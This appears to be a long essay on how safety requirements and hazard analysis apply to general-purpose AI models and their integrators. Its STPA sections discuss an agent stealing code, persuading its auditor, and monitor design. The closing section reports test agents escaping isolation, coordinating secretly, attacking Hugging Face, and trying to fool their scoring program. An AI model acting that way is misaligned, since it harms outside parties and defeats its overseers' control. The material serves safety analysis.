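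In this example, the recipe assistant gets no safety requirement because its makers looked for hazards and found none. Its users are adults who know what they can eat and how to cook it. If somebody sells the assistant to people with nut allergies, it needs a safety requirement, even though the model hasn't changed.

These numbers can also change. If the draft letters read so well that the doctor misses half of the dangerous errors, *b* is 0.5 and p_max falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Relins and Birks doubt that police guidance can rely on human oversight as heavily as it does, partly because general-purpose models produce fluent justifications that only look like explanations. *p* also measures different failures in different uses. A failure of the letter writer might be an omitted allergy, while a failure of the dose adviser is a harmful number, so a developer who learned the probability of the first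 would still not know the probability of the second.

A cautious developer might try to satisfy everybody by meeting the strictest requirement of all. For a known list of uses, this is the smallest p_max on the list:

p_strictest = min over all uses u of T_u / (d_u × b_u)

For the three products here, the minimum p_max is 10⁻⁷. But a health service could then open a national dose-advice line that gives 10,000 unreviewed answers an hour, with the same tolerance of 10⁻⁶ harmful answers an hour across the whole line. That would lower p_max to 10⁻⁶ / 10⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰. Another customer could have a lower *T* or a higher *d*, so the minimum is undefined until someone finalizes the list of products. If the developer allows for every possible use, with no limit on *d*, the bound goes to zero, which means the model must never fail, and no finite number of tests could show that it won't.

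In practice people will put any model to a finite number of uses, and one of these will turn out to have been the most demanding. The developer can't know which one on the day of release. Even if the developer could calculate the safety requirement for that use, applying it to every use would hold a recipe assistant to the standard of a national medical service.

### Why an accuracy score cannot fill the gap

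Developers measure how often their models are right, but the result can't serve as a general-purpose safety requirement because errors affect safety differently in each product. Suppose a model gets 1% of the questions in a broad test wrong. If that error rate applied to each product, it would be 100 times too high for the letters, 100,000 times too high for the dose advice, and irrelevant to the safety of the recipes.

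The figure probably doesn't apply to each product, though, because a model can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on one kind of question. If one question in a thousand concerns doses, and the model gets 10% of those wrong and everything else right, it scores 99.99% overall, but its failure rate on doses is a million times the limit.

It is often unclear what counts as right in open-ended text. A hospital letter can contain only correct facts and still leave out the one that matters. Relins and Birks describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning that nobody has specified precisely enough what is to be measured. They cite 2025 work by Rein on programming tasks, chosen because automated tests could check the answers. Programming ought to be one of the easier cases, yet much of the code that passed the tests was still unfit for use.

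Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety does not require high reliability. Weather models used in aviation make wrong predictions, but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes, so the errors seldom become hazards. In the formula, *b* is small. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety goals make sense only for a wider system. He thinks a simpler model or some other solution would be better in many safety-critical settings.

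Generic scores also leave out what people do with an output. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) give the example of a publicly owned railway that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. The ranking determines which applications staff see first, and if they are short of time, they may just choose the people at the top. A test of the model alone cannot measure this effect, which depends on workload and incentives. Holmes and colleagues propose that organisations first write down who is involved, how the work is done, what matters to them and how the AI could affect it, and only then choose what to measure. This is good advice for the railway, but the model's developer cannot follow it for every customer.

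### Unknown uses, misuse and harm that adds up

The problem so far has been that the developer doesn't know how the model will be used. But a general-purpose model can also cause harm in ways the formula would miss even if the developer knew every use.

If the hospital describes its letters and the doctor who checks them, somebody can in principle do the analysis. The obstacle is the number of uses and how fast people invent them. Relins and Birks argue that older AI tools needed labelled data and specialist engineers, which kept them few and specific enough for regulators and auditors to keep pace. Now someone can create a new application just by writing a prompt.

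In misuse, by contrast, the harm comes from correct output that the user asked for. The formula counts failures, but when a fraudster asks for a persuasive email and gets one, the model has succeeded, and a lower *p* makes it a better tool for fraud. Dobbe makes the same point about facial recognition, which can work perfectly and, when used maliciously, reliably marginalise a group of people.

Safety engineers do consider harm from systems that work as intended. McDermid and colleagues describe a recent standard on the "safety of the intended function" of road vehicles, under which engineers ask whether a car would be safe when it has no faults. Engineers can examine the intended function because a designer intended it, but in misuse the relevant intention is the user's, and the user has good reason to hide it.

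Other harm appears only when many uses are added together. If 1,000 hospitals use the letter writer and each is exactly at its limit of 10⁻⁴ dangerous letters an hour, the total is 0.1 an hour, or more than two a day. Engineers can account for this by setting *T* for all the hospitals together, provided they know how many there are. Shared flaws make the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that a problem in one widely used system can affect many users at the same time. For example, an update that makes the model leave allergies out of letters would affect every hospital at once. It would help little to have a neighbouring hospital check the letters with the same model.

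Some of these harms can occur without any failure. If most employers in a trade use one model to rank applicants, an applicant whom it ranks low may be unable to find work at all, even if each employer's tool meets its own requirements. One employer's tool could never cause this alone. In *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Stamos sorts AI harms by who causes them: the AI system, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian; a person using AI as a tool, as in deepfake fraud; or widespread adoption, as with mass job losses. It is hard to see what limit on *p* for any single product would prevent those job losses.

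### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Misuse is also the main subject of *AI safety is not a model property*, the 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually lacks that information, and an attacker can make sure that it does.
3. Without the information, the model must treat harmful and harmless requests alike, so it either refuses both or answers both.
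4. Refusing both usually costs too much.

If these are true, developers can't prevent most misuse by changing the model, and the main defences have to be somewhere else.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email fits all four premises. The harm depends on the page behind the link (premise 1), which the attacker need not show the model (premise 2). The same text could be a genuine reminder or marketing, so the model can't distinguish these cases (premise 3), and a model that refused to write emails would be useless to many honest people (premise 4). They think the best defences are email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

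They also argue that a developer would have to stop a model from helping with any bioengineering to make sure it could never help bioterrorists, because most of the questions bioterrorists would ask are about synthetic biology in general. And a model that refused to write anything false could still help with disinformation. They cite research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

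Some of the premises are stronger than others. Narayanan and Kapoor mention exceptions to the first, including child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The third is hard to dispute, since a model that receives the same text in two situations cannot tell them apart.

The second premise depends on how people use the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument with a longer attack, in which the attacker scans social media profiles, picks out targets, writes to them, and uses the stolen passwords. They argue that no single step looks malicious to the model because the plan exists only in the attacker's code. This holds if the attacker calls the model separately for each step. If one AI agent carries out the whole attack, the plan is in the model's context, and the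 model is much more likely to recognise a crime. An attacker could respond by splitting the work up again, though this would be less convenient.

Another option is to give the model more context. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model with extensive access to users' personal information would create new risks, such as theft of that data. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes the more modest proposal of verifying users and letting only verified ones receive outputs that could serve good or bad ends. A verified microbiologist and an anonymous stranger could then get different answers to the same question. The proposal is still high-level, and it would not help when the attacker is a verified user.

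The fourth premise seems to be the crux. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader objected that the model can't determine whether the subject consented, and they agreed that this was an ordinary case of missing context. But they still thought that refusing to generate any nude images was worth the loss to users, while refusing to write emails was not. So a developer can build a restriction into the model even when it lacks context, if the harm is bad enough and honest users lose little. The decision then depends on the harm and the loss, which differ from one kind of request to another.

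### Abilities that matter almost everywhere

O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model. That reply is strongest here, because some abilities seem dangerous enough that a developer should deal with them in the model, or at least before release, without waiting for an integrator to describe a product.

McDermid and colleagues think that the dangerous capabilities in Google DeepMind's early framework are better understood as "particular risks" than as hazards. These capabilities include fully automating cyberattacks and helping people without expertise to develop known biological threats. Aviation engineers use the term "particular risks" for failures whose consequences may reach far beyond the part that failed. For example, when an aircraft engine bursts and its casing does not contain the fragments, the aircraft loses thrust, and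 the fragments may also cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

The recipe assistant's makers found no hazard in recipes, but a user who can get the assistant to ignore its instructions may gain access to much of the underlying model's ability. If the model can plan an attack on a power grid, the recipe assistant needs protection against this too. A requirement can therefore come from the model's abilities, without any analysis of the product. That requirement is incomplete because those abilities alone do not give *T*, *d* or *b*, so the developer knows that it needs a safeguard but not how often the safeguard may fail.

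Narayanan and Kapoor have moved slightly towards this view, at least on cyberattacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they expect it to help for only a few months, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best closed ones. They would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and schools.

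### The systems that developers run themselves

The other reply is that many developers do have a system. They run chat products, sell access to their models through APIs, and use the models internally. They could carry out more of the classical derivation in some of these cases than in others.

A company that runs a chat product designs the screen, the filters and the standing instructions to the model, so it knows the architecture except for what users do with the answers. It can also see what people ask. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a notable advantage of closed models, because an investigator reviewing an account with hundreds of requests has far more evidence than a model that must judge each request as it comes. The company could use the same records to estimate *d* for, say, questions about doses. But it would still have to guess whether the person asking is a nurse with a reference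 book or a parent alone at night, so *b* remains uncertain, and people can bring new uses to the product every day.

A developer that sells programmers access to its model sees the requests that an integrator's software sends, but may not know about the doctor who reviews the letters or the page behind the link. If it publishes the model for anyone to download and run on their own machines, it doesn't see the requests either.

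"No enclosing system" is least true of internal use, because the developer is also the employer. It decides who may use the model, what the model can connect to and who checks its work, so it could in principle write all four documents, including an analysis of the hazards in its own operations. The criticism from Barrett and colleagues is therefore stronger here than for a product on general sale. Google DeepMind's safety case was about internal deployment, so the company could have asked its teams which of them would use the model.

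## Assuming a context of use and passing the assumptions on

Companies that make car parts have a milder version of the same problem. A microcontroller maker sells one chip to many carmakers and doesn't know which vehicles the chip will go into, so it has no hazard analysis to start from. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, lets the company assume one. The standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Its supplier develops it for an assumed system, and somebody must check the assumptions before building it into a real one. ISO (2012) explains the idea in a part of the standard that gives guidance but sets no requirements.

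### How a supplier works without a vehicle

ISO explains safety goals with the example of an airbag, where the hazard is that it inflates when there is no crash. To prevent this, engineers could fit two independent accelerometers, pointing in different directions, with two firing circuits, so that the airbag inflates only if both circuits close. Suppose a supplier makes just one of these accelerometers, for any carmaker that wants it.

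The supplier begins by making assumptions about the rest of the system. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) lists what engineers would normally know by this stage, including the system's purpose, operating modes, environment, interfaces and the results of a hazard analysis. The accelerometer's supplier has to assume all of this. In particular, it assumes that the carmaker will fit a second, independent accelerometer.

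Next, the supplier derives safety requirements as if the assumed system were real. ISO 26262 classifies hazards by how severe they are, how often people are exposed to them and how far a driver can control them, and uses this to assign an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. The supplier picks a level for its component and does the analysis and testing required for that level.

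The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, describes how a component's supplier records its assumptions in a safety manual. The manual contains the "assumed safety requirements", which the component meets, and the "assumptions of use", which the buyer must satisfy. The supplier also produces a safety case for the assumed requirements.

The carmaker still has to derive safety requirements from its own vehicle, compare them with the assumed ones, and check every assumption of use. A car with only one accelerometer would fail this check. If something does not match, the component is unsuitable or the carmaker must add safety measures. The carmaker must also meet any requirement that the component does not cover and justify every departure from the manual.

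The supplier's claim is therefore conditional. Šljivo and colleagues write such claims as contracts, pairs ⟨A, G⟩ in which the component guarantees G if the assumptions A hold. Some behaviour varies with the setting, so they add "weak" contracts ⟨B, H⟩, in which the component guarantees H only if both A and B hold. For example, an algorithm's accuracy may depend on the physical properties of the machine it runs in, so an accuracy guarantee belongs in a weak contract. If an assumption is false, the component may still work, but nobody has shown that it will.

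A missing assumption is harder to deal with than a false one. Šljivo and colleagues describe two related components whose timing depends on the settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Only one of the two contracts includes these settings, so an integrator who checked every assumption in the other would still not know that they affect timing.

### A trajectory planner and an electric motor

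*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the approach to software that plans a car's path. The planner must support three functions: lane keeping with cruise control, assisted lane changes, and fully automatic motorway driving. Its operation is initially limited to German motorways with no pedestrians or bicycles, at temperatures between −20 and 50°C and wind speeds below about 74 km/h. The car has no trailer or roof rack. The planner receives a complete list of nearby moving objects every 50 milliseconds, and a map that is always accurate.

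Some of these assumptions are very strong. A driver who walks along the hard shoulder after a breakdown violates one, and another is that the map is always accurate, which is true of no real map. A carmaker would therefore have to do a lot of work to use the planner safely. But the supplier's own task is manageable, because even this "out of context" analysis assumes that the planner could go into only a short list of vehicle types, all known in advance down to the brakes and suspension.

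Without such a list, it is difficult to set safety requirements for even a simple part. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor, which might raise a car window or help to turn the steering wheel. If it stops, the passengers may get wet or the driver may struggle to get round a bend. If it starts when it shouldn't, it may trap a child's fingers or push the car towards oncoming traffic. A supplier that assumes the motor will be used for windows has shown nothing useful to a maker of steering systems. If the supplier assumes steering instead, the motor will be much too expensive for windows, and the supplier may still have missed the hazards of using it in a hospital bed.

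The car industry has also found it hard to divide the work. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in applying the approach across a typical chain of carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip makers, even though they all work to the same standard.

### What the developer of a model can record

The developer of a general-purpose model could follow the same steps for any use it chose to assume. It already publishes documents that resemble a safety manual. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model, and model documentation describes its intended tasks, test results and known limits.

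To serve as an assumption of use, a statement in these documents must be specific enough for an integrator to check and must come with a guarantee. "These error rates hold for English text of up to 20 pages" meets both requirements, while "Do not rely on the model for important decisions" meets neither. A usage policy typically states assumptions without a guarantee, since the developer lists prohibited uses but does not promise any particular failure rate to customers who comply.

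Cohere, which sells models to businesses, goes a little further. *Command A* (2025), its report on one such model, acknowledges that the company does not control the deployment context. Cohere therefore trains the model to follow a default set of safety rules and lets integrators select other "safety modes" through their standing instructions. This resembles a weak contract, with the chosen mode as B and the matching behaviour as H. But the strict mode blocks a set of sensitive topics entirely, and restricting topics is a crude substitute for a safety requirement. If the blocked topics included self-harm, a hospital could not use the strict mode in an assistant for psychiatric nurses.

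The integrator has to derive the rest: the hazards of its product, the values of *T*, *d* and *b*, and what counts as a failure. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a sensible rule for dividing such work. Each organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has sufficient information and capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under this rule, the developer would identify foreseeable uses and misuses and report known risk factors to integrators.

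With a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, the integrator cannot see the parameters or most of the training data, and may not know what filters the developer runs. If the model starts to behave differently, the integrator may not be able to tell whether the developer has updated it, changed a filter, or done nothing.

According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a supplier should verify a safety element for every possible configuration or argue why it is acceptable not to. A chip with 20 on-off settings has about a million configurations, which a computer may be able to check. For a language model, the nearest thing to a configuration is the integrator's standing instructions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible instructions that are 1,000 words or fragments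 long. The supplier cannot test them all, so it has to argue why testing only some of them is acceptable.

Another difficulty is that a reusable component often has functions the buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows this if the buyer can ensure that they are deactivated, though ZVEI notes that aviation projects may have to remove the code altogether. A hospital that wants help with medical records cannot remove a model's ability to write phishing emails. It can filter the model's answers and instruct it to discuss only medicine, but these measures are weaker than deactivation because users sometimes get around both.

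In *What's Your Context*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address engineers who have to integrate closed models anyway. Such models are already going into safety-critical products, including conversational assistants in clinics and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. Feakins and colleagues argue that these models can be developed in ways too complex for established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context. They appraise existing methods and set out considerations for both the model and the product, building on the BIG argument, a general structure for AI safety cases. They present much of this as a restatement of open problems, so integrators are unlikely to find a finished procedure in the paper.

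### A clinical assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads a patient's record and lists any drug allergies before a doctor prescribes anything. The assistant will use a closed general-purpose model. The model's developer knows nothing about this hospital, but it has assumed that some customers will summarise medical records. The promises and figures in this example are illustrative.

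| Subject | What the developer could state in advance | What only the hospital can state |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted allergies | The model omits a recorded allergy at most once in 10,000 | How many omissions are tolerable, and what else will catch them |
| Records | This rate holds for typed English records of up to 20 pages | Whether its own records are like this |
| Conflicting documents | The model points out when two documents disagree about an allergy | Which document staff should believe |
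| Updates | Customers get 90 days' notice before a version changes | Which tests to repeat before switching |
| Breakdowns | The service is available 99.9% of the time | How doctors check allergies in the meantime |

The developer can make the promise about omissions because the record determines whether the list is complete. A complete list must include the penicillin allergy on page 3, whoever asks for it. But the developer still had to guess that this task would matter to someone, and it couldn't make such a promise about a task it hadn't thought of.

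Whether one omission in 10,000 is good enough depends on the hospital. Suppose that it will tolerate one occasion in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, on which an omission leads to a patient receiving a drug that the record warns against (*T* = 10⁻⁵ per hour). Once every five hours, a doctor is about to prescribe such a drug and relies on the list (*d* = 0.2 per hour). Separate prescribing software misses one case in twenty (*b* = 0.05). The highest acceptable probability of an omission is then

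p_max = 10⁻⁵ / (0.2 × 0.05) = 10⁻³

The developer's promise of 10⁻⁴ is ten times better than the 10⁻³ the hospital needs. But the promise does not cover some of the hospital's patients, whose records are 200 pages long and partly in scanned handwriting. The hospital needs its own evidence for these patients, which by the 3/p rule means testing the model on about 3,000 allergies in such records without an omission. A large hospital could do this with old records and enough staff to check the answers.

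The calculation also depends on an assumption about the hospital's own software. If the prescribing software reads only a coded list of allergies, and a nurse has typed the allergy into the notes instead, the software will miss it every time. For those patients *b* is 1 and p_max falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the rate the developer promised is twice the maximum, even for short records. No developer could have discovered this in advance. Similarly, for products in which software retrieves documents for a model to use, McDermid and colleagues want the safety of the retrieval justified in the argument for the specific product, separately from the argument about the general-purpose model.

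### Deviation classes

All this assumes that the hospital has thought of the right hazards. To help, McDermid and colleagues want upstream analysis to supply general classes of failure, which they call "GPAI deviation classes". Integrators would use these as prompts in their own hazard analysis.

The model for this is HAZOP, in which engineers brainstorm by applying a fixed set of guide words to each part of a design. ZVEI quotes a set that ISO 26262 suggests for software, including "too late", "too often", "not at all", "stuck-at" and "too high". An engineer analysing a steering lock might apply "too low" to the speed signal and realise that the lock could engage in a moving car. The guide word is generic, but it prompts the engineer to ask a question that would otherwise be easy to forget.

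Distributional shift could be one such class. The hospital's engineers would ask which of their inputs could be unfamiliar to the model, such as handwritten notes, children's records, or a drug that came on the market after the model's training. For each, they would ask what the model might do and who could get hurt. If the model fails to recognise the new drug's brand name, it might leave an allergy to that drug off the list. The hospital would then have a specific cause of a hazard and a possible requirement, such as checking every drug name against its current drug list and sending unknown names to a pharmacist.

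For guide words, ZVEI advises engineers to replace "the signal is too high" with "the signal is more than A", where A is the value at which the software is expected to behave differently. "Unfamiliar" needs to be made specific in the same way, but this is much harder because the hospital doesn't know what was in the model's training data. It may have to settle for conditions it can observe, such as the length of the record or the date a drug was approved.

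McDermid and colleagues describe the proposal as speculative. A signal can deviate in only a few ways (late, early, high, low or missing), but nobody has a comparably short list for text. Even for ordinary software, ZVEI leaves experts to judge whether they have found all the failures. The experts who know how a language model fails usually work for a different organisation from those who know the hospital. Deviation classes would give the two groups something to exchange, which seems worthwhile even if the list is never complete.

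### What EU law requires developers to tell integrators

In the European Union, the law now partly determines what developers must pass on. *Article 53* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation, and keep it up to date, so that integrators can understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and meet their own legal duties. The duty is subject to trade secret protection. It does not cover models under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless they pose systemic risk, which is the Act's category for the most advanced models.

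The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is intended for, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data. An integrator can use several of these as assumptions, but the list includes no failure rates or test results. Article 53 separately requires the provider to document its evaluation results and give them to the authorities on request. The hospital could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without some test results. The general wording of Article 53 supports this argument, but the minimum list doesn't establish whether the provider must give the hospital those results.

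A voluntary code of practice comes with a form that marks each item as intended for integrators, the EU's AI Office or national authorities, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code also agree to document each version of a model and keep the documentation for ten years, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains. If an integrator needs more information to understand the model, the time limit for an answer is 14 days from the request, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*.

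A stronger duty applies when the integrator's product is "high-risk" under the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that suppliers of components, including models, must then make a written agreement with the integrator that specifies the necessary information and capabilities. This is closer to what ISO 26262 expects, because the two parties can discuss a particular product. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as AI used in employment or critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

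The duties under Article 53 are already enforceable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). An integrator that doesn't get the documentation it is owed can complain through a channel that the European Commission describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

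These rules work best for a simple chain with one developer and one integrator. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) points out that real products often combine several models and services, and models build on each other's outputs. It also identifies a gap: after a serious incident, the model's provider has few duties to help reduce the risk if the product is not high-risk or uses a model without systemic risk.

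The open-source exemption may matter less to safety than it seems. A hospital that downloads a model has no right to the Annex XII documents, but it can keep one version indefinitely, run any test it has the resources for, and be certain that nobody has changed a filter without its knowledge. But it still lacks the developer's knowledge of how the model was built and where it tends to fail.

### Users who never see the assumptions

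The procedure depends on the integrator, who reads the manual, compares its assumptions with a real product and rejects the component if they do not match. When people use a model directly, nobody does this. A parent who asks a chat assistant about a child's dose of paracetamol is unlikely to have read its documentation, and has no hazard analysis to compare it with.

The developer can show the assumption on the screen, with a warning to check medical answers with a professional. In ISO 26262 terms, though, the warning only communicates an assumption of use, and somebody must still make sure the assumption holds. The carmaker can be required to show this with drawings and tests, but the parent using the system at midnight cannot, and may be using it because no professional is available.

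Other users know the assumptions and ignore them. A usage policy that forbids fraud amounts to an assumption that no user is a fraudster, but the only users it needs to restrain are fraudsters, who ignore it. The policy still gives the developer grounds to close an account. But a safety case that covers only people who follow the policy provides no evidence that the model is safe when others break it.

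Developers can often tell when an assumption is false. If a chat service records thousands of questions about doses every day, its developer can no longer reasonably assume that people don't use the service for medical advice. The developer has to include those people, and what they do with the answers, in the system it analyses.

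## Drawing a wider system around the model

The wider system around a chat assistant might include a parent who asks about paracetamol, the child who needs it, the packet's printed instructions, and the staff who decide how the assistant should answer medical questions. Fault tree analysis handles such a system poorly because the child can be harmed without any part of the system failing. For example, the assistant might correctly state the adult dose, and the parent might give the child exactly that amount.

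Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for systems like this. It is based on an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. Engineers use STPA for aircraft, cars and railways, and researchers have recently applied it to the companies that develop AI.

### The steps of STPA

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe four steps, which also work for the midnight dose.

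Analysts begin with the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. Here the loss is damage to the child's liver. The analysts then draw the system boundary around whatever the stakeholders can at least partly control, and look for hazards inside it. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough, which is a narrower definition than ISO/IEC's. Here the hazard is that the parent relies on a dose that is too high for the child. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the parent must not end up relying on such a dose.

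The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The parent controls the child's medicine and watches how the child responds. The developer controls the assistant through training and standing instructions, and learns from chat records how it behaves. Each controller acts on beliefs about the thing it controls, which can be wrong. For instance, the parent may wrongly believe that the assistant has allowed for the child's age.

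In the third step, analysts ask whether it could be unsafe to omit each control action, take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too late or too soon. A parent can give too much medicine, give the next dose too soon, or keep giving it for too many days. Omitting a dose won't damage the liver, so the analysts can list no unsafe omission for this loss.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The assistant may have quoted an adult's dose, or quoted the right dose, which the parent then measured with the wrong spoon. The child may already have had a cold remedy that also contained paracetamol.

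Each scenario suggests further constraints, and some of them apply to the model. The model must ask for the child's age and weight before it states a dose, and must ask what else the child has taken. The developer could test both. But STPA sets no limit on how often the model may fail to ask. That limit still depends on *T*, *d* and *b*, and nobody knows how many parents check the packet.

### What analysts have found in AI companies

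*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studied an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so a weaker model monitors the agent's work and a human auditor checks whatever looks suspicious. Mylius drew the system boundary around the company and started from a threat model with 18 hazards, then concentrated on one, the agent sending secret code to outsiders.

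The responsible team can shut the agent down, but this control action is unsafe if the team delays it after an attempted theft. In Mylius's loss scenario, the company urgently wants the agent's results, so the team keeps it running with extra monitoring, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the agent persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work. Testing the agent's persuasiveness might reveal that it could sway the auditor, but no test of the agent would show who has the authority to shut it down.

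Mylius also explains that where a system's safety depends on a model lacking some ability, analysts can use STPA to specify what an evaluation of that model has to show. The design in this example assumes the weaker model is incapable of deception, so the company would need evidence of that before relying on it as a monitor.

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to analyse a similar system, a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They identified six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the AI works too fast for its overseers to detect a problem and step in. For each hazard, they wrote one constraint to prevent it, one to get the system out of it, and one to recover after a loss.

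They also applied two related methods. With the first, they found that the companies' published frameworks and similar documents name a role with the authority to extend a model's internal use before a full audit, but no matching role with the authority to restrict it. Companies may have assigned that role privately. With the second, they examined how controls that work as designed can weaken over time. For example, staff might remove alerts that never catch anything while the amount of AI-written code awaiting review keeps growing. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they reduce the margin for error.

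STPA is easier to apply to a product with a definite purpose. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The paper identifies hazards such as the tool emailing out a report that still contains errors. The constraint that the tool must not send such a report is obvious, and the tool's makers can build it in.

The two company studies began from similar scenarios but identified 18 and eight hazards, respectively. Carlucci and colleagues expect such differences, since analysts have to judge where to draw the boundary and what counts as a controller. They value the method because it lets others inspect those judgements. It can't show that a list of hazards is complete, but it is still more systematic than the workshops and expert discussions that Mylius found in the companies' own frameworks. The effort also seems manageable. Mylius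 cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Correcting these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

A more serious limitation is that both studies list only losses to the company, such as stolen code, lost revenue or legal trouble. Harm to an outsider counts only if it affects the company, for example by damaging its reputation. Mylius says that a full analysis may include other people's losses, and Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate, higher-level system.

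### Joining the model's argument to the system's

A list of constraints does not show that a system meets them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for the whole safety argument, which is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded.

The top-level argument is an ethical one, that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. It depends on a separate argument for each system involved that the system is safe enough throughout its life, both within and outside its intended operating context. Each system's argument depends in turn on arguments about its models. For a purpose-specific model such as a pedestrian detector, the model argument is the AMLAS safety case. For a general-purpose model, there is a separate claim for each dangerous capability, either that the model cannot cause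 an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the connection between system and model with a purpose-specific model that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers changed the training to penalise such changes, and the figure fell to 8%. They had linked a clinical hazard to a model behaviour that they could measure and reduce, although 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

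The connection is looser for a general-purpose model, because its argument starts from capabilities rather than from events on a ward. Habli and colleagues want developers to show with high confidence that, for example, a model does not hide its behaviour during tests, and to assess the safety risk as soon as the context of deployment is known. An integrator can see from this structure which part of the argument is missing, but still has to identify the hazards.

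A developer doesn't always have to wait for an integrator, though, because it chooses the context in which it tests its models. In July 2026, one company's tests harmed another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents and turned off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of them got around the isolation, worked together, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

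Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some test tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

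OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity, but the people on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

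Wijk and colleagues focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. The evidence about missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. It may be incomplete, but it is probably reliable, since the company had little reason to invent mistakes.

### An STPA of the tests, in hindsight

The table reconstructs, after the event, part of what an STPA of OpenAI's test operation could have contained. It is not OpenAI's own analysis.

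| Element | What the analysis would state | What happened |
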